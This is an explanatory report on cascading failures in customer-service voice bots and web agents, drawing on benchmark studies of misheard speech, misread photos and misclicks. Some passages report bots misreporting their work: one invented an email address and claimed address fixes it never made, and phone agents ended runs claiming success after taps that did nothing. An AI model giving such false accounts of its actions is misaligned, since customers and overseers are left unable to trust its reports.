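# Cascading failures in customer-service bots and web agents built on multimodal models

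## What multimodal service bots and web agents are, and what makes a failure cascade

Companies have used chatbots to answer customers for years. Older chatbots matched a question to a stored answer, and a bad match did little more than waste the customer's time. Many newer ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text, and they can also look up an order, cancel a booking or issue a refund. A multimodal model also takes in images, audio or screenshots, so a customer can send a photo of a cracked kettle instead of describing it.

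An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. A service bot is an agent that deals with a company's customers by chat or voice and can act on their accounts. A web agent operates websites using screenshots, the page's code or both. Organisations already use agents to process documents and handle customer queries, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government.

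Because these systems can act, an early mistake can affect everything they do afterward. If a bot misreads one digit on a photographed label, it may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong order.

### The agent loop

The scoring project of OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security) acknowledges that agentic AI has no settled definition. Reid and colleagues choose a narrow one, in which a system counts as an agent only if it runs a loop where the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The "harness" is their term for the software that runs this loop, and the "scaffold" is the extra software that gives the model tools, memory or a view of a screen. To refund a customer, the model produces a text request that the harness turns into a payment, so the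 model never touches the customer's account itself.

Suppose a customer rings to say that her kettle arrived cracked, then uploads a photo. A speech recogniser turns her words into text, and an image reader extracts the order number and a description of the damage from the photo. These can be separate programs, or one multimodal model can process the sound and the picture directly. A separate recogniser passes a single transcript to the next component, without any uncertainty about whether she said "fifteen" or "fifty" unless it includes a confidence score.

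The policy model chooses the agent's next action. (The name is unrelated to the company's returns policy, a written document included in the model's instructions.) It can reply to the customer or make a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to act. A call to look up an order might contain only the order number. The program runs and returns a result, and the policy model chooses the next action using that result.

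An agent's results accumulate in memory. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists afterwards, and lists the tools an agent called and the information it retrieved among the contents. If the agent misreads an order number, memory stores that too, and on the next turn of the loop the policy model receives the error in the same form as the correct results.

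Some agents also have an evaluator, usually another model call, that judges whether an action or a whole run is correct. When a case goes beyond what the agent is allowed to do, a handoff transfers it to another agent or a person. The recipient may get only a summary, without the photo that would reveal any mistakes in it.

Systems differ in how much of this the model controls. OWASP describes a range from hardcoded sequences of steps to fully conversational agents, whose decisions all depend on the model's reasoning and the conversation so far.

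### What the two kinds of agent see and change

OWASP's examples of a service bot's work include appointment scheduling and returns processing. The bot receives what the customer sends and what the company's tools return, and it can change only what those tools allow. If the company provides a refund tool with an upper limit and no tool for editing addresses, the bot cannot exceed that limit or edit an address, however badly it misunderstands the request. Within what the tools allow, its calls can write directly to the system of record, the database that the company treats as correct.

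A web agent works through an interface made for people. OWASP cites OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released as a research preview, which performs interactive web tasks for users. Such an agent may be able to change anything the logged-in user can, including the basket, delivery address and payment. The effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A web agent often works for the shopper rather than the shop. In that case, it can't check the shop's database to see what a click did and has to infer the result from the next page.

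The faults differ accordingly. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and sorts the ways agents go wrong into 36 types across 12 components. The interface problems it lists include misread text, clicks on the wrong element and pages that have not finished loading. It also describes ambiguous instructions: a user asks the agent to "click this button" on a page with several buttons, and the agent has the right kind of action but cannot tell which button is meant. The comparable error in a service bot is a valid tool call with the wrong value in one field.

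The same list of 36 types includes "error propagation", next to stopping too early. It fits awkwardly there because it describes how an error at one step, such as a misclick, affects the steps that follow, and many of the other types could cause it.

### From a fault to a cascading failure

Dependability engineering, which studies why computer systems fail, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a cause, such as glare on the label or a weakness in the image reader that makes it confuse 3 and 8. An error is the resulting wrong state inside the system, such as a wrong order number in the agent's memory. A failure occurs when the user receives something other than the correct service, such as a refund to the wrong order.

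A fault in how the image reader handles the digit 3 can lie dormant until somebody photographs a label containing one. The resulting error can still disappear before it does any harm. For example, if the misread number matches no order, the lookup returns nothing and the bot asks for another photo. Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A wrong number from the image reader is a failure of that component, but an external fault for the policy model that receives it. A chain forms when one component's failure becomes the next one's fault in this way.

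A seed error is the first wrong reading, claim or action from which later errors follow. In a cascading failure, a seed error passes uncorrected into later steps, agents or records, and its effect widens. An error that goes uncorrected but has no wider effect is isolated. For example, the bot might misread the order number and tell the customer that her replacement will come on Tuesday instead of Thursday, but nothing else builds on that mistake. If the same misreading leads the bot to open a stranger's order, refund it and write "arrived damaged" on the stranger's record, the failure has cascaded. Two accounts are now wrong, and whoever opens the stranger's record next starts from a false note.

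Correcting the first mistake in a run and repeating the later steps helps distinguish a cascade from several independent errors. A bot might misread the label and also get the 30-day return window wrong. If correcting the label reading also fixes the return window, the second mistake followed from the first; otherwise, it had its own cause. Models can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun may not be enough to tell. Mistakes with a shared cause fall between the two cases, because neither produces the other but they aren't independent. For example, an evaluator that runs on the same model as the image reader and looks at the same blurred photo may misread the same digit and so miss the error it was meant to catch.

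Later steps can miss an earlier error when they have nothing to check it against. Reid and colleagues observe that software engineering suits agents unusually well because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. They contrast it with long-horizon planning, where there is no ground truth to check a plan against and early errors compound over every later step. Customer service probably falls somewhere between the two. An order database will reject an order number that doesn't exist, but a refund on the wrong order goes through without an error.

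OWASP (2025) includes cascading failures, as item ASI08, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious security risks in such systems. The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes the item as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a fuller definition on a slide still labelled "Release Candidate": a "single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", and a chain of autonomous actions amplifies the harm. In its example from network defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative, and their automated responses shut down systems that nobody was attacking. According to the trade publication SC Media, the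 visible symptoms OWASP names include rapid propagation, spread from one tenant of a shared system to another, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

That wording covers only spread across agents, which leaves out a bot that works alone. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, attributes to OWASP a broader formulation that also includes spread across sessions and workflows. OWASP also describes how a single agent can cause a cascade by itself, under the name "cascading hallucination". A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model generates. The agent reviews its own output or recalls it from memory, treats the falsehood as established and relies on it again. The definition should therefore include spread within one agent as well as between agents, whether the initial error is accidental or caused by an attacker.

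### How testers check an agent's work

Service bots are hard to grade by reading their conversations, because two good conversations about the same refund may look very different. Testers often build a small simulation of the business instead. They fill a database with invented customers and orders, give the agent tools to read and change it, and write a policy for the agent, such as allowing refunds only to the original card and within 30 days. Another language model plays the customer. It follows a script that says who the customer is, what she wants and which facts she knows, and it reveals those facts as they become relevant.

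When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. A missing refund, an extra refund, or a refund on the wrong order counts as a failure. Testers can evaluate web agents in much the same way by running them on a copy of a website and checking what the site has stored once the agent stops.

This method is appealing because it scores what the agent did rather than how well it talked. A courteous conversation that ends with the wrong order refunded still fails. But the comparison shows only that something went wrong, with little indication of where. A run in which one seed error caused errors in four later steps gets the same mark as a run that went wrong only at the last step. A false promise that changes no record passes, unless the testers also check what the bot told the customer. If the simulated customer types the order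 number, the test never exercises the speech recogniser or the image reader, so it misses the errors that multimodal input introduces. The simulated customer can also stray from its script, and the agent may then lose marks for the simulated customer's mistake.

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will keep succeeding. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials, and say that reliability matters most in many contexts. Testers can measure reliability by resetting the database and running the same case many times. Reliability is the more useful measure for a company that handles thousands of returns a week.

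### A returns bot in five stages

A simple returns bot makes it easier to follow an error from start to finish. It always works through the same five stages in the same order. A real bot might not, but the fixed order makes it possible to calculate how often an early mistake reaches the end.

| Stage | What the bot works from | What it produces | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the label | The customer's photo of the label | An order number | It reads a 3 as an 8 |
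| 2. Look up the order | The order number | The item, the price and the customer's account | It opens someone else's order |
| 3. Judge the damage | A photo of the item, the order and the written returns policy | A decision and an amount | It takes a shadow for a crack |
| 4. Pay the refund | The decision, the amount and the order | A payment | It pays the same refund twice |
| 5. Write a note | The results of the earlier stages | An entry in the customer's record | It describes damage that the item never had |

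Only stages 1 and 3 process images. The other three rely on what earlier stages pass to them, so they can work correctly and still produce a wrong result. With the misread 3, if the lookup returns an order for a pair of shoes, stage 3 could catch the mistake because the photo shows a kettle. It would miss the mistake if the stranger had also bought a kettle, or if the bot compared the photo only with the returns policy and not with the order.

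Up to that point the mistake has done no harm, and a second photo would fix it. Stage 4 moves money, which somebody then has to recover. Stage 5 leaves a note on the stranger's account that remains after the conversation ends, and the next bot or employee to open that account will probably take it as fact.

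## How misheard speech and misread photographs derail a service request

In the returns bot, the misread 3 led to a real order that belonged to someone else. On the phone, a similar mistake often comes earlier, while the caller is still proving who she is. The bot searches for a customer who doesn't exist and can't go any further.

### One call, from audio to action

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice bots with a program that plays the customer and speaks over a simulated phone line. They published the transcript of one call to an online shop. The customer, Mei Patel, has a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child, and she wants to exchange it for the easiest one with the fewest pieces. She also thinks she mistyped her address.

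Her speech reaches the bot as phone-quality audio with street noise and short gaps. The bot has to transcribe it because the shop's tools accept only text. The shop's policy then requires the bot to verify her identity by finding her account by email address, or by name and zip code. A look-up tool returns either a customer ID or an error. With the ID, the bot can open her orders. Before it changes one, it must list the details and get a "yes" from her.

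Patel's call went wrong within 22 seconds, and noise wasn't the reason. The bot made up an email address and searched for it. No account matched, so this did no harm, and the bot asked her to spell her name. It talked over her halfway through, but it pieced together "Mei Patel" and the zip code and found the right account a minute into the call. It then found the jigsaw order and offered her a 500-piece puzzle. She said yes, but the bot went silent for five seconds, she moved on to her address, and the exchange was never made. Of the four database changes she needed, the bot made one, correcting the address on her profile, though it told her it had also fixed the address on her orders.

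### Why one wrong character is enough

If a speech recogniser transcribes a kitchen shop customer's request as "I want to return the cattle I bought", a language model can work out from the rest of the sentence and her order history that she means a kettle. But nothing in the conversation shows whether her surname is Patel or Patil, or whether her order number contains a B or a D. A simple look-up needs an exact match, so one wrong character makes it fail.

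Long details are especially error-prone. If a recogniser gets 99% of characters right and its errors are independent, it would get a whole 20-character email address right only about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, hides errors in the few words that a request depends on. It counts the words that a system gets wrong, drops or adds, and divides by the number of words spoken. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, point out that one wrong character makes a confirmation code unusable but barely affects the rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation with 10,776 English words, of which only 183 were names. Deepgram, the recogniser with the largest gap in accuracy between names and other words, got names right 9.7 percentage points less often, but this added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate.

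That study is weaker evidence that names are harder for recognisers in general. Only Deepgram's gap remained clear after a statistical correction for 13 comparisons, and no system had a clear gap in quiet English recordings. Much of the trouble came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. The names were also those of people, products and apps, such as Maria and Notion, whereas callers to a service bot have to give more unusual details. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) requires a recogniser to reproduce such details exactly, including email addresses, claim numbers, tracking numbers, product codes and words spelled letter by letter.

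*τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests whether voice agents can collect such details over several turns of conversation. By its strictest measure, the chance of getting a detail exactly right in all three attempts was 46.7% for phone numbers, 3.3% for made-up names and 1.7% for medications. A phone number has a fixed format and only ten possible symbols in each position. The medications came from a fixed list, but the agents never saw it, so they couldn't use it to correct what they heard. Of the 81 failures that the agents caused, human labelers attributed 42 to transcription and 16 to faulty logic, and the labels for 15 remained in dispute.

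Many of these errors stop the call before they can spread. If the bot hears "Patil", it probably finds no such person at that zip code, and Patel's call is frustrating but her account is unchanged. The danger grows after the identity check, because the bot then collects new details that it can't match against an existing record. Patel's profile listed her at 443 Maple Drive, and the bot correctly changed this to 445. If it had written 449, the database would have accepted the address, and her next parcel would have gone to a neighbour. Database checks count both a failed lookup and a wrong address as failed calls, so pass rates don't show how often misheard details are saved.

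### How much of the failure comes from hearing

Ray and colleagues tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which take in audio directly, on 278 tasks from a simulated shop, airline and phone company. A program checked the final database, and a language model checked what the bot had told the customer. The researchers also gave the same tasks to text models for comparison, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85% of them. The voice models completed 31% to 51% when callers had American accents and a quiet line, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

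Some of the gap between 85% and 51% probably comes from the time available for reasoning rather than from hearing. A text model can spend as long as it needs on reasoning, but a caller will notice a long silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, completed only 54%, and the best voice model came within three points of that on clean audio.

Results also differed between businesses, which the overall average doesn't show. In the shop, where calls depend heavily on names, emails and order numbers, GPT-4.1 completed 76% of tasks by text. On clean audio, OpenAI's voice model completed 71%, but Google's completed 45% and xAI's 48%. Misheard speech is a more plausible explanation for the lower voice scores there.

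The researchers then added one difficulty at a time to the shop calls. Varied accents lowered the pass rate by 10 points on average, interruptions and other natural turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. With accents, xAI's model lost 18 points and Google's lost 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Bogavelli and colleagues object that the test changed the caller's persona along with the accent. Part of the 18-point drop may therefore be due to how the caller behaved.

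Two people labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls, which is close to what dependability engineers would want to know about a seed error. Some of the calls came from tasks that text models completed but most voice models failed even on clean audio. The rest came from tasks that most voice models completed on clean audio but failed under realistic conditions.

| First critical error | Failed on clean audio (43 calls) | Failed only under realistic conditions (48 calls) |
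|---|---|---|
| Bot reasoned badly or ignored instructions | 13 | 16 |
| Bot misheard the customer | 10 | 16 |
| Bot invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Bot missed speech or stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Bot ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer made the mistake | 9 | 5 |

The bots caused 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second. Mishearing accounted for about a quarter of the failures in the first group and a third in the second. Logic errors were more common than mishearing on clean audio and equally common under realistic conditions, so perfect speech recognition would have prevented only some of these failures.

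The two categories overlap. Ray and colleagues count it as a logical error when a bot doesn't ask for a spelling or confirm a detail, but those steps would have caught a mishearing. They also describe the identity check as the main bottleneck in both groups, where bots got names and emails wrong even after customers spelled them out. They chose these calls to isolate the difficulties of voice, so the proportions may not hold for failed service calls in general. The labels cover only the first critical error, so they don't count the later mistakes that followed from it.

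### A separate recogniser, or one model that takes in audio

The alternative to a model that takes in audio directly is a pipeline of a speech recogniser, a text model and a program that reads the reply aloud. If the transcript contains "Patil", the text model can ask the customer to repeat her name, but it can't check the audio. A model that takes in audio directly can work from the sound, although it still has to write the name correctly in the tool call. After a failure, engineers can inspect a pipeline's transcript to see whether the recogniser or the text model was at fault. The source of the error is harder to find with a single model.

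Bogavelli and colleagues compared the two designs on 213 scenarios covering airline customer service, a healthcare HR desk and an IT help desk. They tested seven pipelines, three models that take in and produce speech, and two hybrids that take in audio but use a separate program to produce speech. Each system attempted each scenario five times. The researchers used automatic checks to find calls in which the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions, and reran those calls, which removes a common doubt about such tests.

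On clean audio, the systems correctly identified the caller in 60% to 93% of conversations. The pipelines averaged 77% and the speech-to-speech models 88%. But the best pipeline reached 89%, higher than two of the three speech-to-speech models, so the choice of components seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two designs.

Some identity checks failed largely because the system went silent, rather than because it got a letter wrong. Several pipelines went silent after a short reply such as "Yes, that's correct". Systems of every design sometimes went silent after a caller spelled something out, mostly during the identity check, so asking a caller to spell her name after a mishearing can cause another failure. One pipeline identified 85% of callers overall but 94% in the conversations that finished properly, level with the best speech-to-speech model.

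Across the seven pipelines, the recogniser's accuracy on names, codes and other key details correlated strongly (0.93) with the share of tasks completed. Pipelines that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, while the others completed 60%. This is only suggestive, because the sample is small and the pipelines with better recognisers may also have had better text models. A text model can also fail a task despite an accurate transcript. Of two pipelines that used the same recogniser, Nova-3, the one with GPT-5.4 as its text model completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

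The designs differed more when the researchers made the calls harder to hear. Using 90 of the scenarios, they gave the caller a French accent, added coffee-shop noise, and then did both.

| Change to the call | Average fall in tasks completed, pipelines | Speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | 10 points | No significant loss of accuracy |
| Coffee-shop noise | 10 points | 4 points |
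| Both | 19 points | Within 5 points of clean audio |

This is probably the best evidence in favour of models that take in audio directly, though it rests on one synthetic voice with one accent and one kind of noise. Those models also broke company policy more often, in 78% of conversations compared with 53% for pipelines. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that a bot that never finishes a call has fewer chances to break a rule, so the real difference may be smaller.

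The bot can also introduce errors when it speaks. The speech faults in the test were mostly wrong, missing or confused characters in codes and similar details. A caller who hears the wrong confirmation code cannot tell that it is wrong, so reading details back to the customer gives the bot only limited protection.

### Speech against text in shop and phone-company calls

Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, ran retail and telecom tasks through a pipeline by both voice and text. They divided the voice success rate by the text success rate, so a score of 1 means that tasks succeeded equally often either way. Retail scored between 0.67 and 0.80, and telecom between 0.86 and 1.04. They attribute the difference to the identity check, which retail customers failed more often because the recogniser misspelled names and email addresses.

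The explanation fits the other evidence better than the scores do. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, judged whether each task had succeeded, and their scores differed by up to 17 points on telecom voice calls. The judges were particularly inconsistent when a bot correctly transferred a customer with a locked SIM card to a person, sometimes marking this as a success and sometimes as a failure.

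In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three people score 242 retail and telecom conversations, which appear to come from the same simulated runs rather than live customers. The same voice-to-text ratio, calculated from each person's scores, was 1.0 in every setting except for one person in one retail setting. By these scores, voice hardly reduced success, even in retail. The database comparisons by Ray and colleagues are stronger evidence of a gap between voice and text because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as success.

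The human review is more useful on what happened after a recognition error. Reviewers found frequent trouble with names, order IDs, phone numbers, emails and web addresses, and spelling out a name did not always help. In the telecom conversations, the bot asked customers for their phone number in a set format, misrecognised it when they complied, and asked again. Many of these calls ended in a handoff to a person that more accurate speech recognition would have prevented.

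Singh and colleagues report how often customers still reached their goals after a recognition error, though they don't count the errors themselves. The human scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 in telecom and from 0.20 to 0.65 in retail, partly because the three scorers agreed less on this measure than on any other. All three found that recovery, when it happened, took more than one turn on average, so a misheard detail delays the customer even when the bot eventually gets it right.

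### When the mistake starts in a photograph

Photographs raise the same problem of exact details, since an order number on a label has as little context around it as one a caller reads aloud. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take information from images and act on it. In one task, the agent reads figures from product pictures, works out how many of each item to buy, fills a shopping cart and adapts when the user changes her mind. The test has 258 such tasks, each with three to six images and two to five rounds of conversation. The agent can search among 511 tools, including some that crop, rotate or enhance an image, but it doesn't have to take a closer look.

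A language model judged each run against five requirements, including accurate information and no unwanted side effects, and the agent had to meet all five to pass. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest of the 12 models at 48.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.1%. The smallest model scored 11.6%. These scores may be slightly too low, because in a sample of 100 runs the judge passed 34%, while the majority of human experts passed 44%. The results will also be dated, because newer models have come out since.

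Ma and colleagues calculated a second score, which gives partial credit for how closely the agent's final records match the correct ones. Claude scored 0.85 out of 1. An agent that gets most of a record right but misreads one name loses only a little partial credit, even though it fails the task. The stricter score is therefore more relevant for a service bot.

Misread images caused 53% of the failures. In these runs, the agent followed the right steps but took the wrong information from a picture. This is the closest available figure for how often a misread image led to a wrong value in a tool call. It is probably slightly too high, because an agent can also give the user wrong information without acting on it. Smaller models failed mostly at deciding what to do, while larger ones more often had a sound plan but misread the picture. If the pattern holds, better planning alone will not stop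 service bots from refunding the wrong orders.

Agents also did nearly 20 points worse when the user sent all the images at the start instead of during the conversation. The researchers attribute this to the agent having to return to an early image after dozens of tool calls. A bot faces the same problem when a customer attaches the receipt, the label and two pictures of the damage to her first message.

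How well these results apply to customers' photos is uncertain. Ma and colleagues took their images from existing collections of documents, charts, street scenes and screenshots, and they give no separate results for receipts, shipping labels or damaged goods. Claude completed 55% of the tasks based on documents, charts and tables, 48% of those based on everyday photographs with plenty of text, and 34% of those based on photographs with little text. A photo of a dented kettle is probably closest to the last group. A receipt is probably closest to the documents, but a customer's receipt may be creased, faded and photographed in poor light, so the 55% figure may not apply to it.

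For labels, there is no figure for how often a misread number matches another customer's order. That rate depends on how the company numbers its orders as well as on reading accuracy. If the numbers run consecutively, almost any misread digit will lead to a real order, and the look-up will succeed. If they are long and random, most misreadings will match nothing.

A bot's assessment of damage is harder to test, because there may be no agreed answer to compare it with. Two experienced employees can look at the same picture and disagree about whether a line on a kettle is a crack or a scratch. Testers would first need to measure how often trained staff agree with one another, and then how often the bot agrees with them, using pictures as dark and blurred as the ones customers send. They would also have to separate honest photographs from forged ones, because a bot could describe a forged picture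 perfectly and still pay a refund that isn't owed.

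## How a web agent carries a misread page into its later steps

A web agent that works from screenshots gets a new image after almost every click, so it has many more chances to misread something than a service bot, which may look at only one or two photographs in a whole case. The web agent usually can't check the shop's database, so often the only sign of a misreading is on the next page, which it may also misread.

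### One step, from screenshot to click

Suppose a shopper asks a web agent to buy a white kettle and have it sent to her office. The product page opens with the black kettle selected, so the agent has to click the white option. The harness captures the page as a screenshot, a list of elements from the page's code, or both. The policy model reads this together with the task and a record of recent steps, and chooses the white option as its target. It then identifies the target in a form the harness can use, such as its number on the list or a pair of screen coordinates. The harness clicks there, waits for the page to respond and captures it again.

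Shao, Liu and colleagues examined 40 open-source programs that run agents in this way on websites, desktops and phones (*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, 2026). Of these, 58% relied only on screenshots, 15% only on the structure of the page or screen, and 27% on both. The researchers looked for failures in the tools that connect the model to the screen and found them in every part of the step.

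| Part of the step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the page | The view leaves something out | An agent needed a table column that it could have reached by scrolling sideways, decided it didn't exist and stopped |
| Choose a target | The target isn't there | An agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements |
| Locate the target | The agent picks the wrong thing or rejects the right one | An agent refused to click a usable control because something covered its centre |
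| Click | Something else receives the click | An agent's own status window lay over the "send" button in WhatsApp, so the message never went out |
| Observe the result | The new view is out of date | A program reported that a key press had worked before the screen had changed, so the agent next saw the old screen |

Some of these failures are obvious. The request to tap element 70 caused a program error, much as a misheard order number that matches nothing ends a look-up. But the click on "send" raised no error, and an agent that assumes it worked will tell its user that the message was sent. About a third of the failures in the study, 119 of 335, produced wrong behaviour without a crash or error to stop the agent.

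Models also invent page elements. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested a small text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. Asked to find a Tesla on the used-car site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked "Shop". Most often it tried to use a "Search", "Explore" or "Find" control that the page lacked, apparently because it followed a plan that would suit many other sites. The researchers could partly predict these inventions from the model's internal activity before it began writing its answer.

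The 32.6% figure comes from one small, older model, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents do this. A harness can also reject an element that isn't on its list, but it can't make this check when the agent clicks by coordinates, because any point on the screen is a valid target.

### How often agents misread the screen

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sort the failures of screen-operating agents into four modes:

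- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the task or what to do next. It may assume that a failed action succeeded, or stop too early.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** the agent misreads what is on the screen, such as thinking that a menu is open when it is closed.
- **Hidden operation blindness:** the agent needs a control that only appears after another action, such as opening a menu, and doesn't find it.
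- **Grounding error:** the agent has the right target in mind, but its click lands somewhere else.

Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 316 desktop tasks and 50 web tasks, and another language model labelled the failures. On the desktop, cognitive failure appeared in 82.6% of tasks, visual state misunderstanding in 73.1%, hidden operation blindness in 67.1% and grounding error in 27.5%. On the web, grounding error was the most common failure, at 70.0%, while hidden operation blindness appeared in only 8.0% of tasks. They attribute the difference to web pages having many small, closely packed targets and most controls already visible.

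For the kettle, the most likely error is therefore a click that lands just beside the white option. But the evidence is limited to 50 tasks with one small model. A task could also receive several labels. If an agent misses a button and then assumes that it pressed it, the task counts as both a grounding error and a cognitive failure. The percentages therefore don't show which error came first, and someone would have to check the log of each run to find out.

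In a third test, the agent chose single actions for prerecorded screenshots, so it couldn't carry a mistake from one step to the next. Visual state misunderstanding was the most common failure mode, at 45.1% of actions. Agents evidently misread screens often even when they haven't already made a mistake.

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides misreading more finely, into four types. An agent can be wrong about the state of the whole screen, whether an element exists, what an element is like, or how elements relate to one another. On the shop's site, it might mistake the checkout page for an order confirmation, see a white option that the shop doesn't sell, treat a greyed-out button as working, or match the black kettle's price to the white one. In the paper's other four types, which are errors of reasoning, the agent ignores an instruction, contradicts the history or its own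 reasoning, uses faulty logic, or invents a fact.

The classification tries to exclude mistakes that the agent couldn't have avoided. The standard Jin and colleagues use is human experts who see only what the agent sees. For example, if the page doesn't say that white kettles take three weeks to arrive, an agent that promises delivery on Friday has guessed wrong, but a person looking at the same page might have too.

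Three models of about 7 billion parameters hallucinated in 41% to 58% of their answers, according to the most reliable judge model, on requests chosen because they tend to produce errors. These rates would be lower on ordinary requests. They also depend on the judge. GUI-Owl-7B's rate ranged from 39% to 54% across judges. The general-purpose model most often got the relations between elements wrong. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers trained specifically to operate screens, made fewer perception errors but ignored instructions more often.

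### Why the next screenshot may not correct the mistake

If the agent's click misses the white option, the next screenshot still shows a black kettle, but the agent has recorded in its history that it selected white. It then follows the rest of its plan, looking for the basket button, then the address form, then the payment button. On the checkout page, the colour may be a single word in the order summary, and the plan has no step for checking it.

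Aghzal and colleagues provide some direct evidence that agents use their history to choose actions. In about half of the steps where the model chose a valid action, it had already used the same element earlier in the run. In those steps, it still made the same choice when they scrambled its internal representation of the current page's action list, because it could recover the element from its past actions. This saves effort while the page stays the same, but could lead the agent to act on an old view once the page changes.

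Having the agent write down what it sees doesn't necessarily help. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested this by giving models their own answers to questions about the facts of each situation before they chose an action. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose by 15.8 points, to 95.5%, because it had read the facts correctly but had trouble applying the rules to them. GPT-6.1's score barely improved, from 92.8% to 93.1%. Its errors were misreadings, and its answers repeated them, with 114 wrong values across 1,200 situations. If a web agent misreads a page and notes "white kettle selected", the note makes the mistake easier to reuse in later steps.

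Giving an agent more screenshots has mixed results. Choi and colleagues gave their desktop agent full screenshots from relevant earlier runs. Visual state misunderstanding fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6% of tasks, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1% and hidden operation blindness rose from 67.1% to 78.8%. They suggest that the screenshots contained too much irrelevant detail. Storing only the part of the screen around each successful action worked better.

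Written lessons from earlier runs can also distract an agent from the page. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examined shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without lessons but failed with them. The agent relied too heavily on the lessons in 32.3% of these failures and jumped to conclusions in another 22.6%. Some agents followed an outdated pattern instead of inspecting the live page, while others skipped checks because the lessons suggested an action should work. These figures cover only cases where the lessons did harm, so they don't show whether lessons help or hurt overall.

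### Carrying on after a failed action

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when the screen doesn't behave as they expect. The study gave eight openly available models 116 tasks on simulated Android phones, then added a disturbance to each task without changing its goal. Some disturbances enlarged the text or rotated the screen. Others interrupted the agent with pop-ups, or delayed and dropped its taps.

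The researchers report that success rates fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. The 36-point fall seems to come from comparing their own disturbed runs with an undisturbed score from an earlier paper, so the six GUI-Owl models, which lost 13 to 25 points, are a safer guide. The success rate of the largest of the newer GUI-Owl models fell from 67.7% to 43.1%. These tests used phone apps, and stronger commercial models might cope better, but websites also have pop-ups, slow pages and shifting layouts.

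Liu and colleagues then read the failed runs by hand. In some, a tap had no effect and the agent went on to the next steps of its plan as if it had worked. The agent's account of such a run could be coherent throughout and end with a claim of success, even though the screen had never changed. Other agents kept tapping where a button used to be, in extreme cases dozens of times. Some mistook a pop-up for part of the task, or treated closing it as completing the task. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, though the researchers didn't plant these pop-ups as attacks.

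Some failures came after an agent had handled the interruption correctly. It closed the pop-up, then resumed at the wrong point, started over or stopped. It had completed the same tasks when nothing interrupted it. The agent read the page well enough but lost track of its place in the task. Liu and colleagues say that this happened in a "non-trivial fraction" of runs but give no figure.

The false account can also come from the harness. In Skyvern, a web agent, Shao and colleagues found code that marked an action as completed without rechecking the page. The policy model then receives a report of success, and even a better model would have little basis for rejecting it without checking the page itself.

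Of the 335 confirmed failures, 88 (26.3%) began with evidence about the screen that was nonexistent, stale or tied to the wrong target. Another 31.0% arose because the program moved on without a needed check, such as whether its last action had made any progress. One program opened a drop-down menu and took a screenshot, which closed the menu, so it opened the menu again and repeated the cycle indefinitely. Faults in carrying out actions made up 24.5% of the failures, and faults in reporting the results made up 18.2%.

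These percentages describe defects in software and don't measure the odds that a run will fail. The researchers started with about 2,000 reports from developers and users, confirmed 99 defects, and searched the other programs for the same ones. A defect that many programs share therefore counts many times, even if it rarely affects anyone. Still, 65% of the programs lacked a proper check for progress, so agents that keep going after a failed action are probably common.

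### Misread pages in business software

Staff may use web agents to work in their company's customer records. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,756 tasks in six business systems, including customer-relationship and IT service software. GPT-4.1 completed 47.6% of the tasks, and the best agent, which the researchers trained themselves, completed 56.9%. The researchers estimate that people would complete 85%.

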